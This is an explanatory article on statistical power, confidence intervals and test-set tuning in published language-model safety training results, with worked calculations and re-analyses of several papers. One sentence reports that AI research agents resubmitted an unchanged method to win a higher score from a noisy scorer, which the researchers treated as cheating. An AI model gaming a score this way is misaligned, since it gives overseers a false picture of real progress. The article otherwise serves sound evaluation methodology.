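# Statistical Power and Tuning on the Test Set in Published Safety Training Results

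## What is a reported safety improvement, and how can it mislead?

Safety training is further training meant to reduce a language model's harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour. To judge whether it worked, researchers give the newly trained model and a baseline (the original model, or one trained by an older method) the same test prompts and score the answers. The score may be an unsafe rate (the share of answers that give harmful help), an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests or attacks that get a harmful answer), or a win rate (the share of prompts on which the new model's answer beats the baseline's). For the first two, lower is safer. When researchers say a method makes a model safer, their evidence is usually the difference between the two models' scores.

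Every such gap is partly due to chance, because different prompts or a second training run would have given a different number. Researchers also usually train and test several versions, and the one in the abstract is often the one that scored best. Readers can mostly work out with arithmetic how much of a published gain remains after allowing for both effects.

### One result from start to finish

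Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer, a small open model that its developers had tuned for reasoning. The training set held only 30 prompts, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. In each of 300 rounds, the procedure made 30 slightly altered copies of the model by adding random noise to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), scored each copy's answers, and moved the model towards the copies that scored well. An anchor also pulled the weights back towards their starting values to protect the model's reasoning skill.

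A procedure like this has hyperparameters, which are training settings the researcher chooses, such as the strength of the anchor or the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. A full set of hyperparameters is called a configuration. The procedure also makes random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed. The same configuration with a new seed gives a somewhat different model. Latif and colleagues trained each version of their model with one seed.

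They scored the model on 40 further prompts every 50 rounds of training and kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from round 150, when the score was highest.

The test used 200 harmful prompts, 100 each from the public benchmarks AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, and every model answered each prompt eight times. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response gave substantive help with the harmful request. The judge in such studies can be a person but is more often a language model. The unsafe rate fell from 15.4% for the original model to 9.9% for the trained one, a drop of 5.5 percentage points. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems changed little, from 93.0% to 92.5%.

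The same Opus model also supplied the scores during training, so some of the drop may reflect what this particular judge rewards. Model judges can also be unreliable more generally. In the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), they did no better on average than a coin flip when attacks had changed the kind of text they had to score.

### Chance, and the terms for it

Latif and colleagues give a confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points for the drop. A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of a study, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. To get theirs, they drew 200 prompts at random from their original 200, with repeats allowed, recomputed the difference, and did this 5,000 times. The spread of the 5,000 results gives the interval. It reflects how much the drop might vary with a different set of 200 prompts, but not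 how much it might vary between training runs, because each method had only one seed.

They also report a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if there were no true difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If a method has no effect, researchers using that threshold will still find a significant difference about one time in twenty. Each of these findings is a false positive.

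A test can also miss a difference that exists. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size, and power grows with the number of prompts and the size of the difference. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the test detects with a stated power, usually 80%.

Power matters when interpreting an ablation, an experiment that removes or varies one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Latif and colleagues trained a second model with the anchor switched off and everything else the same. Its unsafe rate was 13.8%, 1.7 points below the original model (the figures are rounded). The interval runs from a drop of 3.9 points to a rise of 0.4, and the p-value is 0.124. With 200 prompts, a true drop of a point or two would often produce a result like this, so the result doesn't show that training without the anchor achieves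 nothing. Comparing the two trained models directly is more informative. The anchored model's unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.1.

Latif and colleagues also scored the same saved models twice, with each model always picking its most likely next word, which should produce the same answers both times. The recorded settings matched, but a model trained by a rival method scored 3 points worse than the original in one run and 5.5 points better in the other. The researchers therefore switched to eight answers per prompt for their main analysis.

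*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Which prompts did the choosing?

The 40 prompts used to choose round 150 formed a development set, which many papers call a validation set. Researchers use such a set to choose between configurations, checkpoints or methods. A held-out test set contains prompts that are not used for any choice, only for the final score. Researchers are tuning on test when they make these choices using the score they then report as their result.

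A test set can easily end up serving partly as a development set. Latif and colleagues kept their 200 test prompts out of training and routine checks, but they had seen how earlier exploratory runs scored on them. They disclose this and call the set "development-exposed". Outsiders can't tell how much seeing those scores influenced the final design, though the influence may have been very small.

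*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) separates development data from test data with unusual care. The researchers had AI agents invent training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, so those benchmarks were development data. The researchers hid another benchmark from the agents but used it to choose one of the leading methods for further testing. They point out that it therefore served as a validation set for that choice. Their test was Petri, an audit that simulates adversarial conversations, which they had not used to select any methods.

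One paper can contain both good and doubtful practice. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a small safety training dataset and used separate validation prompts to decide how many examples of each kind to include. They also compared five ways to pick training examples. To set the hyperparameters for that comparison, they trained 108 configurations and scored all of them on the benchmarks SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, which also supplied four of the six scores in the published comparison. All five methods used the same configuration, so the search did not clearly favour the authors' own. But they chose that configuration partly because it "clearly highlights the differences in the data", so the differences would be more convincing on benchmarks that were not used to choose it.

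In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) propose that new benchmarks include a small development split for experimenting, and that researchers base their headline claims on the full set.

### The running example

An invented case, simpler than any of these, will carry the argument from here on.

A team adds a safety term, which penalises harmful answers, to its training objective. The team does not know how heavily to weight the term, so it tries four weights, each with three learning rates, and does one training run for each of the 12 configurations. It scores all 12 on the same 50 prompts. On every prompt, a judge compares the new model's answer with the baseline's and picks the better one, with no ties allowed. The best configuration wins 31 of the 50 comparisons, and the team reports a win rate of 62%.

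The paper also has an ablation. At the learning rate of the winning configuration, the four strengths of the safety term score as follows:

| Strength of the safety term | Wins out of 50 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 27 | 54% |
| Second | 31 | 62% |
| Third | 25 | 50% |
| Strongest | 29 | 58% |

The team concludes that its method makes the model safer and that the second strength is the right one.

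The example rules out ties for simplicity, but real win rates need a rule for them. In *Two to Tango* (2026), the judge sees the two answers without names and in random order, and a tie counts as half a win, so a baseline compared with itself scores 50%. The choice of rule can change the result considerably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness on 100 prompts, comparing its model's answers with those of a model trained by an earlier method, Safe RLHF. The new model won 46, tied 25 and lost 29. Its win rate is 58.5% if a tie counts as half a win, 61% if ties are left out, and 46% if only outright wins count. The published table has no confidence intervals.

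A test of 50 prompts is realistic. Beyer and colleagues found that the usual sets of harmful prompts contain between 100 and 500 prompts, and that researchers often cut them down to 159, 100, 50 or even 40.

The 62% win rate means 31 wins in 50 comparisons, only six more than the 25 expected from a model no better than the baseline. Another 50 prompts of the same kind might have given 28 wins, or 34. This chance variation depends on the number of prompts in a known way, so sample-size formulas can be used to calculate how large a gain must be for 50 prompts to detect it.

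The team also made 12 attempts and reported the highest score, using the same prompts to choose the best model and to score it. Even if all 12 models were exactly as safe as the baseline, some would score above 50% by luck, and the team would have reported the luckiest. Chen and colleagues say that the score of their own best method, the top of roughly 150 scored, is "biased upwards" for the same reason. Some of their AI agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from a noisy scorer, which the researchers treated as cheating. The size of the bias from reporting the highest score can also be calculated from the number of attempts and the noise in each score. The team could have avoided this bias by using fresh prompts for the final score, or by naming one configuration in advance in a preregistration, which is a dated public record of hypotheses, methods and analysis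 made before the data exist.

The ablation is another reason to doubt the claim, though it may look like support. If the safety term works, more of it should help steadily, or help up to a point and then do damage. The scores in the table instead go up, down and up again. The method may really behave that way, but four noisy measurements of the same win rate could easily produce this pattern too, and one can calculate how often they would. The table's data are invented, but real results can also fluctuate like this. When Li and colleagues held the number of safety examples at 1,400 and added increasing numbers of examples meant to prevent over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), the over-refusal rate went from 5.0% to 2.4%, up to 4.2%, and down again to 2.0% and 1.6%.

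### Noise and the wrong target

All three doubts concern noise, but a measurement without noise can still measure the wrong thing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found shortcomings in precision (whether repeated measurements agree), accuracy (whether they are close to the truth) and construct validity (whether the score is a defensible stand-in for the thing one cares about). Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found that one general tendency to refuse could not account for the scores of 81 models on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Statistical models that treated direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text as separate abilities predicted the passes and failures better. A quarter of HarmBench's prompts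 ask for copyrighted text, so a model could noticeably improve its score just by declining to reproduce that text, without becoming any safer with chemical weapons. Testing with more prompts of the same kind, more seeds and a clean test set would make the gain more certain without showing that it came only from copyright refusals.

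## How large an improvement can a few dozen prompts detect?

Even if the team in the running example had trained only one configuration, 31 wins in 50 would be weak evidence of an improvement. Picking the best of 12 scores would no longer have inflated the result, but it could still reflect a lucky sample of prompts.

### Thirty-one wins in fifty

If the new model were no better than the baseline, each comparison would be like the toss of a fair coin. Fifty tosses have 2^50 equally likely outcomes, about 1,126 trillion, and about 30.4 trillion of those contain exactly 31 wins, a probability of 2.7%. Adding the probabilities of 32 through 50 wins brings the total to 5.9%. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme results of 19 wins or fewer, which doubles the total to 11.9%. The p-value is therefore about 0.12, meaning that a method with no effect would produce a score at least this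 lopsided about one time in eight.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows which true win rates fit the data. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true rate from which the observed rate lies no more than 1.96 standard errors away. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For 95% confidence, the multiplier z is 1.96.) With an observed rate p and n prompts, the formula is:

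centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

For p = 0.62 and n = 50, the centre is (0.62 + 0.038) / 1.077 = 0.611. The half-width is 1.82 × √(0.00471 + 0.00038) = 0.130. The interval runs from about 48% to 74%, so the team's model may be slightly worse than the baseline or may win nearly three comparisons in four.

### How often would the test find a real gain?

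Statistical power depends on the true win rate, which is unknown, so the calculation has to assume one. We assume 60%, which would be a respectable gain.

The team needs at least 33 wins out of 50 for a significant result, because the exact two-sided p-value is 0.065 with 32 wins and 0.033 with 33. A model that truly wins 60% of comparisons has a 23.7% chance of winning at least 33. Winning 17 or fewer would also be significant, but this adds almost nothing to the probability. The test's power is therefore about 24%, so it would miss a true 60% win rate about three times out of four. If the true rate were 55%, the power would be only 8%.

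To find how many prompts would give 80% power, one can use a standard approximation:

n = ( (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) )²

Here p is the assumed true win rate. The 1.96 term is for how far from 50% a score must be to reach significance, and the 0.84 term adds enough margin for 80% of scores to do so. For a true rate of 60%, the terms add up to 0.980 + 0.412 = 1.392, and dividing by the gain of 0.1 and squaring gives 194 prompts. For a true rate of 55%, they add up to 0.980 + 0.419 = 1.399, and dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 783. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of prompts. The exact test needs a few more prompts than the formula gives, because wins come in whole numbers.

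Language researchers have done this arithmetic before. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) considers a similar case, in which 65% of people truly prefer one of two dialogue systems. Asking 25 people gives a power of about 30%, and asking 100 gives more than 80%. The paper also estimates the minimum detectable effect for the tests in GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. For the smallest test, which has 147 items, the minimum detectable effect was about 5.3 percentage points, while papers claiming a new record had reported an average gain of 1.7.

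The effect assumed in a power calculation has to come from outside the study's own result, or the researcher can try a range of values, as above. Treating the observed 62% as the true rate gives a power of about a third, but the team learns nothing new from this. Card and colleagues point out that power calculated from a study's own result is just the p-value in another form.

### Why a significant result from a weak test exaggerates

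If 100 teams each test a method with a true win rate of 60%, each on its own set of 50 prompts, about 24 will get a significant result. Significance requires at least 33 wins, so those 24 teams all report win rates of 66% or more. Their average is 69%, which is 19 points above an even score and nearly twice the true lift of 10 points. If the other 76 teams don't publish, readers see only the inflated figures, even though no team was dishonest.

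Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two errors of this kind in *Beyond Power Calculations*. A Type M error is an error of magnitude, which they measure by the exaggeration ratio, the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and sign errors are extremely rare. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and sign errors become a problem below about 10%.

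In the running example, if the true win rate is 60%, fewer than one in a thousand significant results would have the wrong sign, showing the new model losing to the baseline. If the true rate is 52%, the test would reach significance only 4% of the time, and about one in five of those results would have the wrong sign. The rest would overstate the 2-point improvement at least eightfold.

A test can be weak even with a large sample. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. Other research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under one percentage point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result from that survey would have about a 40% chance of being in the wrong direction and would overstate the size of the difference by a factor of about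 25 on average.

These calculations depend on an outside estimate of the true effect, and safety researchers may not have a good one. They could take one from earlier papers on similar methods, but the gains published there may be inflated for the same reason. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique in a psychology methods journal, recommends other tools, including the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would be significant. *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), a post on Daniel Lakens's blog, quotes Gelman describing the calculations as having mainly "rhetorical value" for designing studies and interpreting results.

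Readers of a safety paper can use the critical effect size without guessing the true effect. For a win rate on 50 prompts, it is 16 points. A reader who doubts that a small change to the training objective could produce a 16-point lift should expect any significant improvement on that test to be an overestimate.

### Scoring both models on the same prompts

In the running example, each prompt yields a single verdict, whereas a test of unsafe rates scores each model separately on each prompt. If both models answer the same prompts, researchers can compare the two scores prompt by prompt. This paired comparison usually makes the test more sensitive without requiring more prompts.

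In an invented test with 200 harmful prompts, the baseline gives 30 unsafe answers and the new model gives 20. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.13. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the prompts on which the two models had different outcomes. Suppose the new model fixed 12 of the baseline's failures and added 2 new ones. If the method had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, so the exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 in 14 fair coin tosses, which is 0.013. But if the new model had fixed 25 failures and added 15, the totals would be the same and the p-value would be 0.15. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two unsafe rates alone, but they could if the paper also reported how many failures the new model fixed and how many it added.

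*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the "mid-p" version of the test over the exact version, which is too cautious. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. With it, 32 wins in the running example would be just significant (p = 0.049), and the power to detect a true win rate of 60% would rise from 24% to 34%. The actual 31 wins would still not be significant (p = 0.09).

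Card and colleagues show how much power depends on agreement between the models. In their example, a new model is better by 2 points on a test of 500 items, and the two models have the same outcome on 90% of items. The power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average, the same factor as in the running example, where the power is similar. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 items would be enough.

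Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of prompts that a paired comparison needs:

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent prompts.
- δ is the minimum detectable effect, as a difference between the two models' average scores.
- α is the accepted rate of false positives. At 5%, z(α/2) is 1.96.
- β is the accepted chance of missing a true difference of size δ, so power is 1 − β. At 80% power, z(β) is 0.84.
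- ω² is the variance, from prompt to prompt, of the true difference between models A and B. A model's true score on a prompt is the average it would get over endless repeated answers.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's score when it answers the same prompt repeatedly, averaged over prompts.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that each model gives to each prompt.

Pairing helps because ω² equals the variance of A's true scores plus the variance of B's, minus twice their covariance. The covariance is large when the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. Some harmful requests get past almost any safety training and others get past none, so a test that happens to contain many difficult ones lowers both models' scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. In Miller's illustration, the true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation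 of 0.5 between the models. Pairing then cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. Even with no noise from repeated answers, detecting a 3-point difference would take 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 prompts.

Real answers do vary, and this is where K comes in. Miller keeps ω² at 1/9, sets both σ² terms to 1/6, and considers a test with 198 questions. Raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (The formula actually gives 13.3 and 7.6 for 198 questions. The printed figures fit 200.)

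However, even with infinitely many answers per question, the minimum detectable effect would be 6.6 points, because repetition doesn't reduce the random variation from which questions are in the test. On these assumptions, ten answers to each of 198 questions are no more informative than one answer to each of about 610 questions, which takes less than a third as many answers. Repetition makes sense when good prompts are scarce. On the same assumptions, a test with 50 prompts could detect a difference of 26 points with one answer per prompt, or 15 with ten.

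Miller advises against removing the noise by making the model always pick its most likely next word, unless researchers want to study that setting. Doing so may make the differences between prompts larger. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt 60% of the time and to another 40% of the time, it may now always give one to the first and never to the second. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeating each prompt can't reduce.

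Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these quantities on real benchmarks, mostly of skills such as mathematics and coding. In paired comparisons, repeated answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers greatly reduced the total noise. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison for a model that gets half of them right needs an observed gap of about 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times the threshold.

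Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). Latif and colleagues collected eight answers to each of their 200 prompts, and their original model's unsafe rate was 15.4%. If the rule also holds for unsafe rates, a test with one answer per prompt could have reliably detected only drops of about 7 points or more. Their published interval implies that with eight answers, the test could reliably detect drops of about 3 points.

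All these formulas assume independent prompts. A model that refuses one wording of a harmful request will probably refuse the others, so ten rewordings provide less information than ten independent prompts. Miller found that standard errors for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled after accounting for related questions. Comparing more than two models requires a further extension, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) provides.

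### Which interval to use

Most error bars in evaluation papers come from a simpler formula than Wilson's: the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The number of observations needed depends on the case.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well such intervals work in small tests. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse in smaller tests. On a real benchmark with 20 questions, some intervals extended beyond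 100% and others shrank to a single point. The bootstrap, the resampling method that Latif and colleagues used for their 200 prompts, also did badly in small samples.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each true rate seems before the test, and updates it with the data. Their prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 31 wins and 19 losses, the updated distribution is a Beta with parameters 32 and 20. Its middle 95% runs from 48% to 74%, which matches the Wilson interval to the nearest point. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary, and here it runs from 47% to 75%. To compare two models on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that allows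 for the correlation between the models' scores.

The choice of formula matters little for the running example, where even the simple interval runs from 49% to 75%. It matters much more for unsafe rates close to zero, which safety training aims for. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the simple interval unreliable and the alternatives reasonable, but prefers the Agresti–Coull interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items, but finds that the paired Bayesian method gets worse above about 125. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

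More seriously, Arawjo also warns that statistical tests on raw scores from a model judge can produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. None of the intervals above corrects for a biased judge.

A Bayesian analysis can also give a probability that the new model is better, which depends on the prior. With the flat prior, 31 wins in 50 give a 95% probability that the true win rate is above 50%, which sounds far more impressive than a p-value of 0.12. But under the flat prior, true win rates of 90% and 52% are equally likely, which is hard to believe for a modest change to training. A more sceptical prior, with 95% of its weight between 40% and 60%, lowers the probability to 84% and the best estimate of the win rate to 54%.

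### When the new model never fails

When a safety paper reports that the trained model gave no harmful answers, the simple interval is useless because p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has no width. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, proposes the Wilson interval for this reason.

Medicine has a quick alternative called the rule of three. If a model's true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives 5.8% when n is 50, and 3/n is a close approximation, in this case 6%. So a model that fails on about one prompt in 17 still has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 50 prompts. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, such as Wilson's, is slightly higher, at 7.1%.)

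Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it when a trial has shown no cases of a side effect. It also works for subgroups, such as when a paper reports zero failures in a category with only ten or twenty prompts. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Those prompts must also resemble the requests the model will get in use, including those that attackers choose deliberately.

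If the baseline rarely fails, even a perfect score may not be a statistically significant improvement. In the exact two-sided version of McNemar's test, five prompts that change from failure to success, with none changing the other way, give a p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. If the baseline fails on only 5 of 50 prompts, then even eliminating every failure would not be significant at the 0.05 level.

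In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English and between five and eight when the same prompts were in each of five other languages. By the rule of three, the English failure rate could still be as high as about 4%. Every prompt that failed in another language had passed in English, so the changes all go in the same direction. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06 for Tagalog, which had five failures, and 0.008 for Swahili and Bengali, which had eight each, so three more failures are enough to make a doubtful difference fairly convincing.

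Small counts can be just as hard to interpret when they suggest harm. *PresenceBench* (2026) tested how language models adapt to a user's state. Human raters found that models fell below a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases when given an added policy for adapting, and in 1 of 72 without it. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7 and a p-value of 0.116. *PresenceBench* reasonably treats this as a hypothesis for further study and does not claim that the policy made the models less safe. The result doesn't show that the policy is harmless either, because the interval allows for an increase of nearly 16 points in the failure rate.

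### Sample size and detectable difference

The table below lists thresholds for tests of different sizes. The second column gives the lowest win rate that is significant under the exact test, and the third gives the true win rate needed for 80% power, using the approximation above. The fourth column is for a paired comparison of unsafe rates with one answer per prompt. It assumes a baseline unsafe rate of 15% and uses Wang's rule of thumb, so it is only a rough guide, especially at 50 prompts. The last column applies the rule of three. All the figures are for one pair of trained models, and variation between training runs would add uncertainty.

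| Prompts | Lowest significant win rate | True win rate detected with 80% power | Drop detected with 80% power from a 15% unsafe rate | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | 69% | 14 points | 6% |
| 100 | 61% | 64% | 10 points | 3% |
| 200 | 57.5% | 60% | 7 points | 1.5% |
| 500 | 54.6% | 56% | 4.5 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 53.2% | 54% | 3 points | 0.3% |

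## Do published safety results hold up when their sample sizes are taken into account?

Most published safety tests fall in the upper rows of that table, because the usual public test sets are small and researchers often use only part of them. The table below gives the full sizes of some of the sets that Beyer and colleagues list. The margin is half the width of a 95% Wilson interval for a model that gives harmful answers to half the prompts, the rate at which the interval is widest.

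| Public set | Harmful prompts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 3,528 | ±1.6 points |
| HarmfulQA | 1,920 | ±2.2 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | ±4.3 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | ±4.9 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | ±5.5 points |
| XSTest | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | ±9.6 points |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | 50 | ±13.4 points |
| PromptEngineering | 40 | ±14.8 points |

The two largest sets, HarmfulQA and CoCoNot, are less useful than their size suggests. HarmfulQA is very repetitive (20 of its prompts ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end), so its true margin of error is wider than its sample size implies. CoCoNot includes requests that some developers allow.

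Researchers cut prompt sets down to save computing time, focus on hard prompts or drop bad ones. The critics have done it too. A 2024 paper led by Xhonneux used only 40 prompts, and one led by Geisler, another of Beyer's co-authors, used 100. Authors often don't report which prompts they kept or why, so readers can't tell whether the subset was unusually easy or overlapped with the training data. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks authors to publish the text of their 50-request sets and explain the selection. It also asks them to state whether they averaged over requests or over categories of harm, because the two averages differ when some categories have more requests.

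Small tests are least likely to detect an improvement when failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) simulates a new model that halves the baseline's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Even with a lenient one-sided test, HarmBench's 400 prompts would detect the change only 19% of the time, and SafetyBench's 2,100 prompts would detect it 59% of the time. For 80% power, each model would need about 3,700 prompts, or about 4,700 with a two-sided test. If the baseline fails on 8% of prompts, half of the eight sets in the simulation are large enough. A set that is too small to distinguish two models can still provide an upper bound on one model's failure rate. By the rule of three, if a model has no failures on 400 prompts, that bound is about 0.75%.

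### What recent safety training papers report

Most authors leave these calculations to the reader. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) lists three years of papers that report attack success rates, and only about 5% of them use statistical tests to check how much the rate varies. Safety training papers that report confidence intervals are therefore probably not typical, but readers can at least check their results.

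Some published safety gains are much larger than the noise in their measurements. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains models to resist harmful requests spread over several turns of conversation, uses five test suites with 500 to 1,400 dialogues each and gives an interval for every score. On the model Qwen3-8B, its best version beats the strongest rival by nearly nine times the half-width of the interval, and the two methods' intervals don't overlap on any suite. *ShallowDefend* also includes less clear comparisons, and advises that "the intervals are worth reading before the point estimates".

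A smaller test can also be convincing. *SafeEvo* (2026) used 159 HarmBench prompts to compare training only a "circuit" that the researchers had linked to safety with training randomly chosen parts of the model of the same size. They trained each version with four seeds and resampled the prompts to get intervals for the difference. The intervals excluded zero for all three model families. On Llama, they also trained 18 random versions. The worst circuit run had an attack success rate of 8.81% (14 of 159 prompts), and the best random run had 11.32% (18 prompts). A four-prompt gap between two models would mean little, but if the circuit made no difference, the chance that all four circuit runs would beat all 18 random ones would be 1 in 7,315.

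Smaller differences are harder to establish. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tests multilingual safety training on prompts translated into many languages. The researchers kept related prompts together when they resampled, so that translations didn't count as independent evidence. Their intervals are about 1.5 to 4 points for averages over languages but wide for English alone, which has at most 200 original prompts. When they checked a subsample with a second judge, differences below two points, including the change in attack success between two stages of training, did not show up consistently.

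The 2025 comparison with Safe RLHF described earlier is also borderline. An exact test that leaves out ties gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the gain may be real, but 100 prompts were slightly too few to establish it.

Error bars don't help much if they reflect the wrong kind of variation. *SHARD* (2026), which judges its method by win rates, did not retrain every model with several seeds because that was too expensive. Instead, it had two trained models answer the same 50 prompts five times. The win rates moved by only a few points, far less than the gaps the paper reports. But this check leaves out the variation between prompts, and 50 different prompts might have moved the win rates much further. *HARC* (2026) gives error bars from three training runs of its own method, but it ran each rival only once. Those error bars show that the method's results are repeatable on the same benchmarks,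 but not how the scores would change with new prompts.

### OpenAI's deliberative alignment paper

The most detailed re-analysis is of OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company taught its o-series models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. The paper compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and claims a "Pareto improvement", meaning that o1 was better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

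Beyer and colleagues tested this claim against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public benchmarks in the paper's main figure. StrongREJECT measures resistance to harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training. The relevant part of XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about stabbing a balloon. The figure had no printed counts, so they estimated them by counting pixels.

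They then ran a z-test on each benchmark, dividing the difference between the two rates by its standard error. On StrongREJECT, the difference was 8.6 points and the standard error about 3 points, so z was 2.9. On XSTest, the difference was 4 points and the standard error 2.6, so z was 1.55. Finally, they repeated the StrongREJECT test with scores from a human check in the appendix of OpenAI's paper.

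| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The public data therefore support an improvement on harmful requests but do not establish one on harmless requests. With human labels, even the improvement on harmful requests is no longer significant. The automated judge marked Claude down by 11 points relative to the human labels and o1 by only 4.5, so most of the apparent gap came from the judge. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that earlier automated judges greatly overstated the success of attacks. It offered a new judge that agreed better with people, but a judge can agree well with people overall and still score one model more harshly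 than another.

The human result doesn't show that the models were equally safe. Assuming 313 labels per model, as Beyer and colleagues do, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.5 points in Claude's favour to 6.5 points in o1's.

The error bars in OpenAI's figure showed one standard deviation, which is about half the width of a 95% interval. On XSTest, such a bar would run from 91.2% to 94.4% for o1 and from 86.8% to 90.8% for Claude. These bars don't overlap, so a reader could easily take them as proof of a difference, although the p-value is 0.12.

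The re-analysis also has weaknesses. It estimates counts from a figure, but this is a minor problem because *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which follows OpenAI's StrongREJECT protocol, reports scores very close to those estimates (0.88 for o1 and 0.79 for Claude 3.5).

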